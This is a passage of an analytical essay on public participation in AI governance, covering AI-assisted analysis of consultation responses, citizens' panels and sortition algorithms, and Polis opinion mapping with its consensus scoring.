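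Consult saves a lot of time and money. In a review of the English and Welsh water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Horton (2025) reports in *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* that experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. They presumably checked only a sample, because a reviewer in the later evaluation typically needed 19 seconds per response, and checking 50,000 responses at that speed would take over 260 hours.

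### How well the software does

The Incubator for AI ran its biggest published test on a consultation about disability benefits, where 125 people checked Consult's themes for 87,738 answers. It measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult also found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. The score is their harmonic mean:

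F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a reviewer finds themes A and C in an answer and Consult finds only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1, and the score is about 0.67. The team calculated the score for each answer and took the average.

Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, higher than the 0.710 for two reviewers compared with each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of answers, while two reviewers gave identical themes for 65 per cent. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

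This does not quite follow, because the reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and decided whether to change them. Each reviewer's final version therefore differed from Consult's only by that reviewer's changes, while the two reviewers' versions differed from each other by both sets of changes, except where they made the same ones. So when the changes are mostly matters of taste, Consult will be closer to each reviewer than the reviewers are to each other. The result is still some evidence in Consult's favour, since two careful reviewers would both have corrected any glaring mistakes, which would have made their versions more alike. But it does not show how Consult would compare with people who had read the answers without seeing its suggestions, and the obvious way to find out is to ask some people to do that.

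Other results are more reassuring. Correcting Consult's mistakes moved themes by only half a place in the ranking on average, and never by more than three. Consult did equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people, which matters in a consultation on disability benefits. Its mistakes were mostly omissions, since reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* summarises an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, in which Consult scored lower, at 0.76, but its mistakes also had little effect on the rankings.

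The ranking check left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers. That is reasonable for headline findings, but in a consultation on AI risk the most useful answer might be the only one to describe a particular way a safeguard could fail. Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers as making a point outside the agreed themes. Officials should perhaps read those answers first, whether a person or a program does the sorting.

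The Department for Transport has built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute for the roughly 55 consultations it runs each year, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation*. Computer Weekly reports that the Institute's researchers found it fairly easy to get a language model to sort replies, but harder to design proper human oversight and a sound test of performance.

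Canada told the public less about its method than the British team, which published its code, its scores and enough detail for outsiders to criticise them. ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and said that staff checked the work at several stages to ensure that at least 90 per cent of responses went into the right category. That standard would allow up to about 6,500 answers to be in the wrong category. ISED did not explain how it judged success, and BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* criticises ISED for disclosing neither its prompts nor its sorting criteria.

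### Campaigns and machine-written replies

When analysts rank themes by frequency, anyone who can send many replies can change the ranking. Campaign groups have long done this openly by giving supporters a form or template letter. Those supporters are real people with real opinions, so it would be wrong to discard their letters. But 5,000 copies of one letter contain only one argument, and counting each copy as a separate observation overstates how widely people outside the campaign share it.

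In the benefits consultation, the Incubator for AI evaluated replies from a campaign website separately from the rest. Its reviewers found these replies difficult. Two people scored only about 0.48 against each other, and Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In a second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to about 0.86, which the team found encouraging. A better list of themes may explain some of the improvement, but such a large rise could also mean that the second group of reviewers was more willing to accept the themes Consult had chosen.

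Fraud is a bigger danger than campaigning. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many used real people's names without their consent, and one student had generated millions under invented names. Much of the text was repetitive, which helped investigators. A language model can now write each comment differently, with its own anecdotes and spelling mistakes, so searching for duplicates would catch far fewer fakes.

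Consult's evaluation does not help with this, because it tests whether the themes match the text, not whether a person wrote it. Consult could perfectly sort a fake reply about a fake disabled mother. Governments could ask respondents to prove who they are, but that would deter some of the people with most reason to stay anonymous, such as an AI company employee who wants to report a danger. Banning machine-written text would also be a mistake. Aaronson and Moreno recommend chatbots to help people understand technical questions and write replies, and someone who struggles with written English may well express her views better with one. The safest course is probably to treat a consultation as a source of arguments and give little weight to the number of replies, because repeating an argument does not make it stronger.

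### What governments publish afterwards

After sorting the replies, officials should tell people what they heard and what they did about it. In a March 2024 speech, Davidson said the NTIA had "listened to concerns" about open models, but he did not say which ones. By Aaronson and Moreno's dates, he gave the speech six days before the consultation closed. The agency said in its July report that it had sought comments, but Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in the report showing how the comments had influenced its conclusions.

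Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The ministry claimed that citizens' comments had improved the document, and told Moreno by email that its technical team had analysed them carefully. There were only 73 replies, so six days might have been enough to read them. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes, so respondents could not check the ministry's claims.

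After five months, Australia's government published an interim response that linked its measures to the concerns raised. For example, many submissions had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails and promised to consider a permanent one. Aaronson and Moreno still put Australia on the same level as the other two because none of them really changed policy in response to comments. A temporary group is a modest result, but Australia explained what it had done and why, which is most of what a government promises under *consult*. A scale that gives this the same rating as Colombia's six days is not very informative.

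Canada published a summary that does not give numbers. For instance, it reports that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, but not how many did. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the government's account of its experts' reports with the reports themselves. He found that the experts had disagreed about how quickly to regulate AI, while the summary presented trust as a shared goal. He used chatbots to summarise the 32 reports, so his comparison has some of the weaknesses he was criticising, but anyone can check it because the government posted the originals. He adds that the government did not post the public's replies, although ISED's page links to a dataset.

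BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, searched the replies in that data for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. It concluded that Canadians are as worried about AI's harms as they are excited about its benefits. That conclusion is too strong, because the list of harm words included "ethical" and "privacy", so a respondent who wrote that privacy rules were hurting start-ups would have counted as worried about harm. The figures also describe people who chose to reply, rather than Canadians in general.

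An international comparison suggests that it is uncommon for governments to publish how they handled public comments on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, assesses 24 countries' readiness to govern AI, using public evidence up to August 2026. A country earns one of the top two grades for public participation if it has consulted the public on AI since 2024 and has either published how it handled the comments or opened a complaints channel that covers AI. Nearly 40 per cent of the countries, or nine, earned one of those grades, though some may have qualified through a complaints channel rather than a published explanation. So at least fifteen of the 24, as far as the assessors could find, have not both consulted the public on AI and published how they handled the comments.

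The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) also scores governments on participation, but it measures whether they consult civil society organisations, not the general public, when drafting AI policy.

### What respondents wanted and what governments decided

Canadian respondents asked for transparency, strong oversight, risk-based certification and strict liability, according to ISED's list of themes. They also wanted public education about AI, computing infrastructure under Canadian control and support for Canadian firms. Geist expected the government to make audits and risk-based regulation key parts of its strategy.

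He was wrong about that. The strategy includes more than C$2 billion to expand the use of AI and teach people about it, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). But Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, reports that the government plans no regulation specific to AI and will rely on updated privacy rules. The strategy therefore favours respondents who wanted spending and education over those who wanted binding oversight. A government is entitled to make that choice, particularly when its respondents are not a representative sample, but it should say that it has rejected some of what it heard. Instead, ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises to be open to AI's opportunities and candid about people's concerns, a description that would fit almost any policy, and calls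 this "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted".

Most of Aaronson and Moreno's recommendations are meant to attract more, and more varied, participants. They want governments to advertise consultations through celebrities and other trusted voices, hold regular online town halls and reach out to people without reliable internet access. These are good ideas, but Canada received 22 times as many submissions as Australia and gave a less useful account of what it did with them. Aaronson and Moreno also advise governments to show people how officials responded, which would cost less and probably matters more.

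The British government's 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply broad principles to AI, without new legislation. The consultation drew roughly 400 respondents, according to Lord Holmes in City AM. In February 2024 the government confirmed its proposed approach but accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules.

In July 2024, the NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them for the time being, which was close to what many commenters wanted. The comments may have persuaded the agency, but it might have reached the same view without them. It is similarly unclear how much the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was influenced by the more than 10,000 comments that preceded it. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and under the plan federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules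 when awarding some kinds of funding. That is roughly the direction OpenAI wanted, but the administration was already hostile to regulation, and a company of that size has other ways to reach the White House.

The UK's consultation on copyright and AI is the one most likely to have changed a government's position. At the start, the government said its preferred option was to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Of the people who answered through the online form, 88 per cent wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and 3 per cent supported the government's option. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. But well-known musicians and the national newspapers had campaigned against the plan for more than a year, and the House of Lords had repeatedly voted for stronger protection for artists, so ministers would have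 known what the creative industries thought without the consultation.

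## Citizens' panels and assemblies on AI

Citizens' panels and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics, and the larger ones are usually called assemblies. Organisers of a mini-public pick a small group by lot to resemble the population, whereas people who answer a written consultation select themselves. The organisers give the group time to learn about an issue and discuss it, and then collect its recommendations.

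Ancient Athens filled many public offices by lot, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz et al., 2026) dates the modern revival of the idea to the 2010s. The most famous recent example comes from Ireland, which wrote its ban on abortion into the constitution in 1983. By 2016, according to Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, politicians could no longer avoid a debate that most of them did not want to lead. Parliament referred the question to 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge. They recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters supported removing the ban.

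### From invitation to handover

Organisers begin by inviting several thousand people or households picked at random. Most ignore the invitation. The organisers then draw the members by lottery from the volunteers, using quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education. This process is called sortition.

In the learning stage that follows, members read a briefing, hear from experts and question them. Facilitators then run discussions in small groups, and reshuffle the groups so that one confident member does not dominate the same people in every session. The groups draft recommendations, which the full panel amends and votes on. The members then give the result to whoever commissioned the exercise, who ideally has promised to respond.

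### The arithmetic of the lottery

Suppose 300 people volunteer for 60 seats, and people who left school at 16 make up 30 per cent of the population but only 10 per cent of the volunteers. A plain lottery would give every volunteer a 20 per cent chance, and people who left school at 16 would get about six seats. A quota matching their share of the population would give them 18. Because only 30 of them volunteered, each would then have a 60 per cent chance of a seat. The other 270 volunteers would compete for the remaining 42 seats, with a chance of about 16 per cent each.

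This seems unfair to the 270, who volunteered on the same terms, but less so if one counts from the invitations. If the organisers sent 10,000 letters at random, about 3,000 went to early school-leavers and 7,000 to everyone else. Both groups get seats for 0.6 per cent of those invited (18 of 3,000 and 42 of 7,000), so the quota only makes up for the difference in how readily they volunteer. It cannot make the 30 volunteers typical of the other 2,970 early school-leavers, who may be quite unlike someone who left school at 16 and wants to spend three weekends discussing AI.

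With quotas for only one trait, the draw is easy, because the organisers can take 18 names from one hat and 42 from another. Real panels have quotas for several traits, and each member counts towards all of them. A panel of two, for example, might need one woman and one man, and also one person under 40 and one over. Suppose the volunteers are two younger women, two older men, one older woman and one younger man. Five pairs meet the quotas, because either younger woman can sit with either older man, but the older woman can sit only with the younger man. If the organisers draw one of these pairs at random, each younger woman has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen and the older woman has a 20 per cent chance, although nobody intended to favour younger women.

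Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, solved this problem by holding the lottery between whole panels and making some panels likelier than others. If panel P has probability λ(P), the chance of person i is

p(i) = Σ λ(P), summed over all permitted panels that include i

Their algorithm chooses the probabilities so that the smallest p(i) is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In the example, it selects the pair of the older woman and the younger man with probability one third, and each of the other four pairs with probability one sixth. Each younger woman belongs to two of those four pairs, so her chance is also one third, as is everyone else's.

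The algorithm meets the quotas and evens out only the differences they do not require, so it could not have reduced the gap between 60 and 16 per cent in the first example. In tests on data from ten real assemblies, it made the chances of selection much more equal than the organisers' previous method did.

A computer's choice may look rigged to anyone who cannot follow the calculation. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) therefore suggest that the software produce a list of acceptable panels, from which the organisers draw one in public, with each entry equally likely. In the example, the list would have six entries, with the panel of the older woman and the younger man listed twice, and the organisers could roll a die to choose one.

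### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in the week of the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data, the campaign group that had just coordinated the open letter to Rishi Sunak, organised the panel, and a specialist firm, Hopkins Van Mil, led the discussions. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* lists the Mozilla Foundation and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery among the panel's supporters.

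The panel was very small. Davies thanks eleven members by name in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, the last of the organisers' daily updates. He mentions a week of deliberation in one passage and four days in another. The panel worked for four days of that week, but its members also attended events at the AI Fringe, so estimates of the hours presumably depend on whether time in the audience is counted. Between those events they questioned experts, compared their own experiences of AI and followed the news from Bletchley.

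On the final day, the members presented seven recommendations. They wanted a global governing body for AI that includes citizens as well as governments and experts, and a British system in which citizens take part in decisions after hearing evidence from specialists. They asked for a campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities, and for training to help people through changes at work, perhaps paid for by a levy on employers. They wanted the national conversation and the panel to continue. They also called for inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs, and for transparency from everyone involved.

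A minister could do little with the request for inclusive collaboration. The recommendation on transparency is more useful because it comes with an example, a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. Investigators open an airliner's recorder only after something goes wrong, to see what happened. With a similar record for its model, a company could protect its secrets in ordinary times but would have to share evidence after an accident. The record would not prevent the first disaster, but most failures are small, and investigators could learn from those.

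The members also reviewed the summit. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration took safety seriously and compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, but they had wanted more about current harms, the climate, the power of technologists, and how citizens should be involved. Marc de Kamps, an expert on machine learning, said something similar about the Declaration and citizens' involvement.

Three of the seven recommendations would give citizens a larger role. This is weak evidence that people who try deliberation want more of it. Connected by Data exists to promote public participation, and its *Annual Report 2023–24* describes the panel and the open letter as two activities meant to influence this summit and later ones. The panel members had also all accepted an invitation to take part. Most people decline such invitations, and nobody asked those who did whether citizens should be at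 the heart of decision making.

The government had not commissioned the panel and so had promised it nothing. At the end of the presentation, Davies asked the audience, which included people from Google, techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whether they could commit to championing any of the recommendations. He had to rely on goodwill, and the panel received a fair amount. Two members, Janet and Sharif, spoke at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel bulletin* (2024). The AI Fringe report gave the panel its own chapter, alongside academia, civil society and industry. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* acknowledges that the panel also contributed to a review of evidence on public attitudes, which a researcher later presented in Parliament.

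Connected by Data published an independent evaluation as well as its own report, which is good practice for a campaign group. But nobody was obliged to respond to the panel, and an evaluation of how well it ran cannot make up for that. The recommendation to keep the panel going is the easiest to check, because it depends only on whether the government has a standing body of citizens. The government evidently had none in 2026, when the University of Edinburgh was still recommending one.

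### What eleven people can represent

All the members came from England, and none from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. The panel's small size is a bigger limitation. A random panel of eleven has a 31 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population (0.9 to the power of 11), compared with about 0.2 per cent for a panel of 60. Quotas can guarantee places for some groups, but eleven places are too few to cover many of them.

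Votes on such a panel are also an unreliable guide to public opinion. Suppose 60 per cent of the country supports a licensing system for advanced AI. A majority of eleven randomly chosen people would oppose it about 25 per cent of the time, even if nobody changed their mind during the discussion. On a panel of 60, this would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

A small panel is better for finding reasons than for measuring how many people hold them. A warehouse worker may describe how a scheduling program affects her, and that is worth knowing whether 2 or 40 per cent of workers share her experience. Small panels can also show that people without technical training are able to follow a debate about AI and contribute to it. The People's Panel did this quite well, and its supporters might have been wiser to claim only that.

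### Belgium's panel

Belgium held a larger panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel's members met on three weekends between February and April, and their main task was to say how AI should develop in Europe over the next five years. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the process in unusual detail.

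The organisers sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 replies (7.2 per cent) and chose 60 people from those who replied. They had sent half the invitations to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. Even so, only two members had no more than a primary education, although the target implied about four. The organisers deliberately gave more than a third of the seats to people aged 16 to 24, because some of them would soon vote in European elections for the first time. That may be a good reason, but it meant that the panel was not representative of Belgium's population.

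All 60 members attended at the start, and only three dropped out. To encourage attendance, the organisers phoned every member beforehand, let people speak their own language, arranged childcare and paid each member 320 euros. On the first weekend, members tried out demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, from medicine to defence, and put questions to experts. They spent the second weekend discussing AI's effects on society, and on the third they finished nine key messages and voted on each.

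The messages include helping workers without replacing them, acting against deepfakes, and keeping a human involved in automated decisions. Nearly everyone supported all nine, but the report records the objections. One member thought making polluters pay for AI's energy use would mainly punish research. Another agreed with the message about human involvement but abstained because he felt he had been able to contribute very little to the debate. More panels should publish this kind of dissent, since a unanimous list of recommendations doesn't show outsiders what the members found difficult.

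Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Scores run from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| There are many useful applications for AI | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| AI could offer the country new economic opportunities | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

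The report describes the change in trust as a rise of 26 per cent, but the increase of 1.2 points is 46 per cent of the starting score. Either way, it is a large change for six days of meetings. The organisers took it as proof that panels transform people, but added that the figures apply only to the panel's members.

It is hard to say whether the members' trust became better justified. They may have learned that AI is less dangerous than they had feared, or they may have trusted it more because they enjoyed the demonstrations. The employment scores are especially odd because hardly anyone agreed by the end that AI threatens jobs, yet the members warned in their own report of rising unemployment, lost pay and difficulty for people who cannot retrain. Perhaps they thought good policy would prevent these harms. A comparison group that answered both questionnaires without attending would at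 least have shown how much opinion was changing anyway.

The first row of the table suggests a problem with the lottery too. Before hearing any experts, members already agreed almost unanimously that AI has many useful applications. People who think AI is mostly hype seem to have declined to take part, and quotas for age and region do not correct for that. Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 citizens' assembly, had a quota for how worried people were about climate change, and an AI panel could do the same for attitudes to AI.

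### Deliberative Polls and other larger exercises

A Deliberative Poll is a mini-public that produces before-and-after survey percentages instead of a list of recommendations. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, bring the participants together to read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Because there is no shared text to write, participants don't have to agree on one and a more talkative member can't control the wording, but participants can only answer questions that somebody else has written.

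AI companies have paid for several of these polls. In October 2023 Meta and Fishkin's group at Stanford brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States online to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Most participants thought that a chatbot could seem human and could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. These results suited Meta, which wanted to build such chatbots, though this does not make them wrong. Meta chose the subject and kept the power to decide how its chatbots would behave. In 2025 the Stanford group organised a similar forum for several companies, including Meta and Cohere, on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

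In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland over four full days. It addressed the assembly's proposals to political authorities and the wider community. The centre also surveyed people in the region about AI beforehand, which lets readers compare what people think before and after they have had time to consider the subject. Belgium could have added such a survey cheaply. The centre said its panel was only as representative as the format allowed, since not everybody can give up four days.

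Large panels are expensive. The Belgian members' fees came to about 19,000 euros, but organisers also have to pay for rooms, facilitators, interpreters and months of staff time. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people for six weekends and cost about £520,000, or some £4,800 a member. Sorting written replies with software costs a tiny fraction of that, but the extra money pays for members to consider the question at length. An assembly member may spend 50 hours on a question that a consultation respondent answers in ten minutes. Whether this is worth the money depends on whether decision-makers use the panel's conclusions.

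### Whether lay people can judge catastrophic risk

Asking 60 randomly chosen people how likely an AI system is to escape human control would be of little use, because they do not know and would not learn it in three weekends. Even researchers who have spent their careers on AI give answers ranging from almost zero to more than 50%.

But a government also needs to know how much risk people will accept, and in return for what. Suppose testers estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and that releasing it would speed up cancer research. Whether the benefit justifies the risk, and whether it matters that the company keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the risk, are questions of value, like the clash between privacy and fairness in the Bletchley Declaration. Lay people can answer these questions if somebody explains them properly.

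This reply is only partly convincing, because facts and values are hard to separate in practice. If one expert tells a panel that the chance is one in a thousand and another says one in ten, the members first have to decide whom to believe. The People's Panel compared itself with a jury, and jurors do have to choose between expert witnesses. But jurors hear two opposed sides, with a judge to exclude poor evidence, and they answer a narrow question about something that has already happened. Organisers of a mini-public can arrange for members to hear opposed sides, but the members still have to judge events that have not happened yet.

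The Belgian organisers took the division of labour further than most by deliberately leaving out how AI works, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological". This seems sensible for a discussion of schools or jobs, but it prepares members poorly for questions about control. The members wanted a human in the loop, and whether a human can supervise a system depends partly on how the system works and how fast it acts.

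To their credit, the members recognised the limits of their knowledge. When they voted on the message about the economy, some said that they lacked the information to produce anything finished and that politicians should inform people better. The People's Panel wanted to hear more about practical safety systems to stop AI becoming a weapon of mass destruction, so its members evidently did not think the subject was beyond them. Neither panel was asked a specific question about catastrophic risk. The panels therefore show that lay people will discuss the subject, but not how well a panel would choose between, say, a pause in training and a licensing system.

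### Who chooses the experts

Petit and Oleart (2026) make a more damaging criticism of the Belgian panel in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They argue that this panel and a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds both built support for policies that big technology companies had helped to shape. By "citizenwashing" they mean staging public involvement to win approval for a policy that the authority has already chosen. They attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel and also observed the Commission panel, which the same consultancy, Missions Publiques, helped to run.

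They report that the Commission asked the 150 members of its virtual worlds panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which assumes that someone should develop them. A manager from Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed the company's promotional video without comment from a critic. An improv comedy troupe answered members' questions alongside the experts. In the final working session, one member was still asking for a definition of the metaverse. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

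The steering was milder in Belgium. Petit and Oleart report that the first weekend's experts mostly described AI's potential, with exceptions such as deepfakes, and that the organisers stressed how far Europe lagged behind the United States and China. The organisers could reply that the members chose the themes and that the experts answered the members' questions. They say they began with the members' own thoughts about AI because a lecture would have imposed a framework. But the 15 demonstrations on the first afternoon also imposed one, since someone who has just tried a useful product is likely to think first about its uses.

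If the aim was to help big technology companies, though, the panel did not serve it well. Its members wrote that a few mostly non-European companies hold too much power and could even endanger democracy, and they suggested a tax on robots. Petit and Oleart have a stronger case that the outcome fitted existing EU policy, since both the members and most European governments wanted Europe to invest in its own AI. That agreement does not prove manipulation, because people can agree with their governments without being manipulated. Two panels drawn from the same volunteers, with different experts, would show how much the choice of speakers matters, but few funders would pay for both.

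The most important criticism is that the panel's remit, as Petit and Oleart observe, treated the development of AI as inevitable, so that contesting it was out of scope. This hardly matters for a discussion of AI in schools, but it matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, where people disagree mainly about whether companies should build the most powerful systems at all, or build them more slowly. If a panel may discuss only how to develop AI well, that question has been decided before the panel meets.

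Some organisers say openly which way they want opinion to move. Greater Manchester has its own People's Panel for AI, unconnected with the one at the Fringe, which aims to bring marginalised communities into contact with researchers. Manchester Metropolitan University says the project also aims to "build public trust in AI and repair negative perceptions created by the media". Onora O'Neill would presumably ask whether some of those perceptions were correct. Campaigners for public participation also prefer certain results, as the People's Panel shows.

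Organisers can reduce the problem cheaply by letting opposing sides nominate the experts, publishing each speaker's financial interests, and letting members call their own witnesses. They can also have an independent committee check the briefing and the question. Belgium had an oversight committee but also asked it to promote the panel to politicians, and people find it hard to publicly criticise something they are promoting.

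### Speed and official response

Negotiators agreed the content of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on 9 December 2023. The Belgian panel first met eleven weeks later, on 24 February 2024. A notice from the Press Club in Brussels reported that there was still a gap between the members' concerns and the Act, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. That finding would have been more useful in 2023, during the negotiations. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry that ran the panel, says it chose the subject because AI had become an extremely hot topic, but negotiations are often nearly over by the time a topic gets that much attention.

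A good panel takes months to recruit and run, and companies release new models faster than that. The People's Panel showed that organisers can work in four days if they accept a very small group. The Belgian organisers asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations, so that the result would not become obsolete. It is still relevant, partly because messages such as "invest in current and future generations" are general enough to apply at almost any time. It is usually better to ask a panel about something that changes slowly, such as who should be liable for an accident or how much risk is acceptable, and to leave the details of testing to a regulator.

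A permanent assembly would avoid most of the delay, because its members would already be in place when a question came up. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent, properly funded assembly with members chosen by random sampling. The proposal came from a one-day event in spring 2026, at which 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public discussed AI policy. They addressed it to the UK Government, although several of their other recommendations were for Scotland's. The participants came as stakeholders, so their support is weak evidence of demand among the general public.

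People who serve on a permanent panel for years learn more, but they also get to know the officials and experts, and gradually stop being ordinary members of the public. Replacing a third of them every few months would probably prevent this.

Even a faster panel is of little use if nobody has to listen to it. In Belgium the members wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision makers to do theirs. The official aim was only to inspire the EU's priorities for the next five years, which almost any outcome could be said to meet. Dubravka Šuica, the European Commission vice-president responsible for democracy, warmly congratulated the members and said she hoped that citizens now trusted politicians and institutions more. The questionnaires suggest that trust barely changed. Average trust in the Belgian government rose from 2.9 to 3.0 out of 5, while trust in the European institutions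 fell from 3.5 to 3.4. The members' belief that citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues rose much more, from 3.8 to 4.4.

The simplest remedy is for a government to promise, before the panel meets, to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects. Ministers could still disagree, but they would find it embarrassing to say nothing.

Kyi and colleagues go further and propose "consent assemblies", in which a mini-public would make the decision itself. A representative group would decide on behalf of everyone affected whether a company may use their data, for instance to train an AI model, and on what conditions. Companies usually ask each person to consent by clicking a button under a text that almost nobody reads, whereas assembly members would know what they were agreeing to. So far, consent assemblies are only a proposal.

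The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, objects that a mini-public with real power requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few people whom they did not elect and cannot remove. A woman whose photographs end up in a training set might reasonably ask why 60 strangers could consent for her. The Irish abortion assembly did not face this objection, because its members only made recommendations and the whole electorate then voted.

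## Online opinion mapping and public input run by AI companies

In opinion mapping, people vote online on each other's short statements, and software works out which opinion groups they form and what the groups have in common. A citizens' panel gives a few dozen people plenty of time to think, while opinion mapping asks much less of each person, so thousands can take part. Taiwan's government made the method well known. Anthropic later used it to ask Americans how a chatbot should behave, and OpenAI has used a different method to ask people in 19 countries similar questions.

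### How Polis works

The best-known tool is Polis. Participedia's *Polis* (2023) traces it to communication problems in the 2009 Iranian protests and the 2011 Occupy Wall Street movement. Its creators published the code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government, so anyone can inspect it or run a copy.

An organiser sets a topic and usually writes the first few statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters for other participants to vote on. Nobody can reply to a statement, which prevents quarrels.

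The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so the software estimates the missing votes. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard technique, to reduce the table to a flat map on which people who voted alike appear close together. Finally, it sorts the people into groups by k-means clustering. This starts from a few provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

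The Polis software groups participants by their votes without reading the statements, so the same votes would produce the same groups whatever the statements said. *Opinion Groups*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives two purposes for the groups. One is to let participants see on the map where they stand and which statements set the other groups apart, and the other is to find common ground.

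### The consensus score

If Polis ranked statements by their total support, the largest group would decide everything. It uses a score called group-informed consensus instead. For each group, the software adds 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the number of all votes, and divides the first by the second. It then multiplies the groups' values together:

score = (agrees in A + 1) / (votes in A + 2) × (agrees in B + 1) / (votes in B + 2) × …

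Suppose group A has 100 voters, group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 15 | 79% | 81/102 × 16/22 = 0.58 |
| Y | 98 | 4 | 85% | 99/102 × 5/22 = 0.22 |

Y is more popular overall, but X scores much higher because most people in both groups support it. The 1 added to the votes in favour and the 2 added to the total votes matter only when votes are few. A statement with no votes in a group gets a value of 0.5 for that group, and one with two votes, both in favour, gets 0.75 instead of 1.

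According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, one small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring well. This helps protect people with a lot at stake, such as taxi drivers whose income is threatened, but it also means that twenty friends could block a statement by agreeing to vote against it.

The project also warns that scores can vary greatly depending on how the software groups people. In the example, if it had put all 120 people into one group, Y would have scored 0.84 and X 0.79, reversing their order. A similar platform, Remesh, usually avoids this problem by having organisers define the groups beforehand, for example as Israelis and Palestinians, and then scores each statement by its support in the group that favours it least. This works well when the sides are already known. On a new subject such as AI, people may not have formed sides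 yet, in which case it is useful to identify groups from the votes.

### Agreement without discussion

Connor (2026), an anthropologist at Leiden University, argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis produces "illusions of consensus". The leader of a Dutch civic association that had tried Polis once and given it up told Connor that he saw no connection between the statements the software had picked out, so he could not tell what the group had agreed on. The leader thought people could reach a consensus only by talking in person.

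The objection to the word "consensus" is reasonable, because people usually reach a consensus by arguing and giving something up, whereas Polis finds opinions they already shared. Finding those opinions is still useful. If taxi drivers and Uber passengers both want every car to have insurance, a government can begin there. Connor's evidence about users is also thin, since it comes from a single trial by one association, and she says she found no other public criticism of this kind.

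Developers have begun to experiment with adding language models to Polis, and Google DeepMind has built a somewhat similar system, the "Habermas Machine". Connor expects such tools to produce bland statements that most people can accept, which look like agreement but leave the real conflicts unaddressed. Ordinary Polis already has this weakness to some extent, because a statement such as "AI should be respectful" will nearly always win more agreement than one about who should lose money. A language model that searches for wording everyone can accept would probably make this worse.

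### From Taiwan to Paris

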